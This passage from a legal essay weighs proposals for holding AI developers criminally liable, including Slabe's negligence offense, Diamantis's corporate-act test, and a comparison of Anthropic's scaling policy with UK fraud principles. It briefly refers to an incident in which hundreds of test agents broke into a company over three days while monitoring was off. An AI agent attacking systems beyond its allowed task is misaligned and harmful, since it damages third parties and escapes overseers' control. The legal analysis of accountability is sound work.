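Slabe describes this as a negligence offense in which the company must prove it was careful. Slabe prefers it to strict criminal liability, which would convict careful developers along with careless ones and might deter useful work. Strict liability could still apply in civil suits or to simple regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline.

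The proposal would probably encourage testing, for the reason given above. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic took weeks even with the company's cooperation, and a prosecutor investigating an uncooperative company could need far longer.

However, Slabe's main example, the Hugging Face break-in, may not fit the offense. It did limited damage, so a threshold high enough to exclude minor incidents might exclude it too. The second element also seems to leave out a company that deploys a model someone else developed, such as the hospital in Mondaq's example.

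Placing the burden of proof on the company could raise constitutional problems. The Supreme Court has let legislatures make defendants prove some defenses, as in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), but it warned of limits. Slabe cites *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Court upheld a food company president's conviction over rats in a warehouse. An executive in that position can offer evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. The offense Slabe proposes would go further, because the company would have to disprove carelessness, which is what makes it blameworthy. Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring the company only to produce evidence of its precautions and leaving prosecutors to prove that those precautions were unreasonable.

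### Diamantis's alternative

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would extend the existing rules on corporate crime. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that an algorithm's conduct should count as a company's own act if the company substantially controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Evidence of control includes the power to design, monitor, modify, override or shut down the algorithm. His *Employed Algorithms* compares such an algorithm to an employee.

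Under this test, Uber would have "acted" when its self-driving car killed the pedestrian in Tempe, because it controlled the car and benefited from the driving program. A social media company generally would not have acted when a user used its platform to commit a crime, unless the company profited from that crime. OpenAI would probably have acted in the Hugging Face break-in, since it controlled the agents and wanted the test results.

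That would not be enough to convict OpenAI. Diamantis's test covers only the act, and prosecutors would still need to prove a guilty mind. In other work, Diamantis proposes inferring one from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused the harm. The attacks by hundreds of agents on the same company over three days form a pattern, but it may show only that the agents were persistent. A court would have to decide whether it is evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

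Diamantis's strongest argument is that if companies are liable for their employees' crimes but not for their algorithms' conduct, they have a reason to hand risky work to algorithms. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019) predicts that some companies will do so before the technology is ready. Judges developed most of the law on corporate liability, so they could adopt Diamantis's test without waiting for Congress.

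Slabe objects that this approach ignores a company's precautions, because respondeat superior attributes the act to the company no matter how careful it was. This objection is only partly fair, because Diamantis separates the act from the mental state so that courts can use a better measure of fault. Diamantis also mentions other scholars' proposals to look at industry norms or a company's ethos, and a framework could matter under either measure. Slabe's other objection, that a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove, is more serious.

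Slabe's offense would be more predictable for a developer with good safeguards, because those safeguards would be a complete defense. Under Diamantis's approach, the value of the safeguards would depend on which theory of corporate fault the court adopted.

### Whether a current framework would be enough

As a test case, the table compares what is publicly known about Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with the six UK principles. The comparison includes both severe harm by a model, which Slabe's offense would cover, and fraud by staff, which section 199 covers.

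| Principle | Severe harm by a model | Fraud by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level commitment | Good: the chief executive decides and the board receives reports | Outside the framework |
| Risk assessment | Detailed for weapons and sabotage, thin for smaller harms | Outside the framework |
| Proportionate procedures | Filters, access controls and monitoring, but with an eleven-month gap in the filters | Some internal criticism of Risk Reports; nothing on sales claims |
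| Due diligence | The Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts | No known checks on sales agents |
| Communication and training | A public policy, but little public evidence of training | The same |
| Monitoring and review | Frequent outside reviews of risk, but no public audit of compliance | An anonymous channel for framework violations only |

The framework alone would almost certainly fail as a defense to a fraud charge. Anthropic would need to produce its other policies, which a court might find adequate. Anthropic would have a reasonable chance of proving the defense after a catastrophe involving biological weapons, provided the filters were working at the time. Its chances would be worse for a medium-sized harm, such as an agent disrupting a hospital's computers, because the framework focuses on much larger disasters.

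OpenAI would have had trouble with the defense after the Hugging Face break-in, even if the harm had only just passed Slabe's threshold, because it had not run its existing monitoring software on those tests.

The burden of proof would matter most in close cases. If jurors thought the precautions were as likely to be reasonable as unreasonable, the company would lose under Slabe's proposal, but the jurors would have to acquit it under the usual American rule.

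### Hindsight and industry custom

Jurors would judge a developer's precautions after something had gone wrong, and knowing about an accident tends to make it look more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those deciding in advance thought it should. Among those who learned that a flood had happened, more than half thought the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

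Section 199 limits the problem of hindsight by asking what was reasonable at the time of the fraud, but an instruction to ignore hindsight may not work very well. A company can help itself by recording how likely it thought a failure was, what each precaution would cost and why it rejected some of them. The outside reviews that METR now conducts would be even better evidence, since the reviewers also write without knowing what will happen later.

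Relying on industry custom carries the opposite risk of excusing too much. A developer could say that its rivals used the same tests and ask jurors to defer to the experts, as American courts have long deferred to doctors' customary practice. Kierans and colleagues note that the tugboat case counts against this argument. Deference is also harder to justify for AI than for medicine, where customs usually rest on long experience and research by many independent institutions.

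It would be fairer to treat industry custom as a minimum. A developer that omitted a test its main rivals all ran would need a good explanation, while one that matched them would still have to show that the shared practice made sense. Official guidance would give jurors a standard that the defendants had not written themselves. The UK act requires the government to issue guidance on preventing fraud, and Congress would be wise to include a similar duty if it adopted Slabe's offense.
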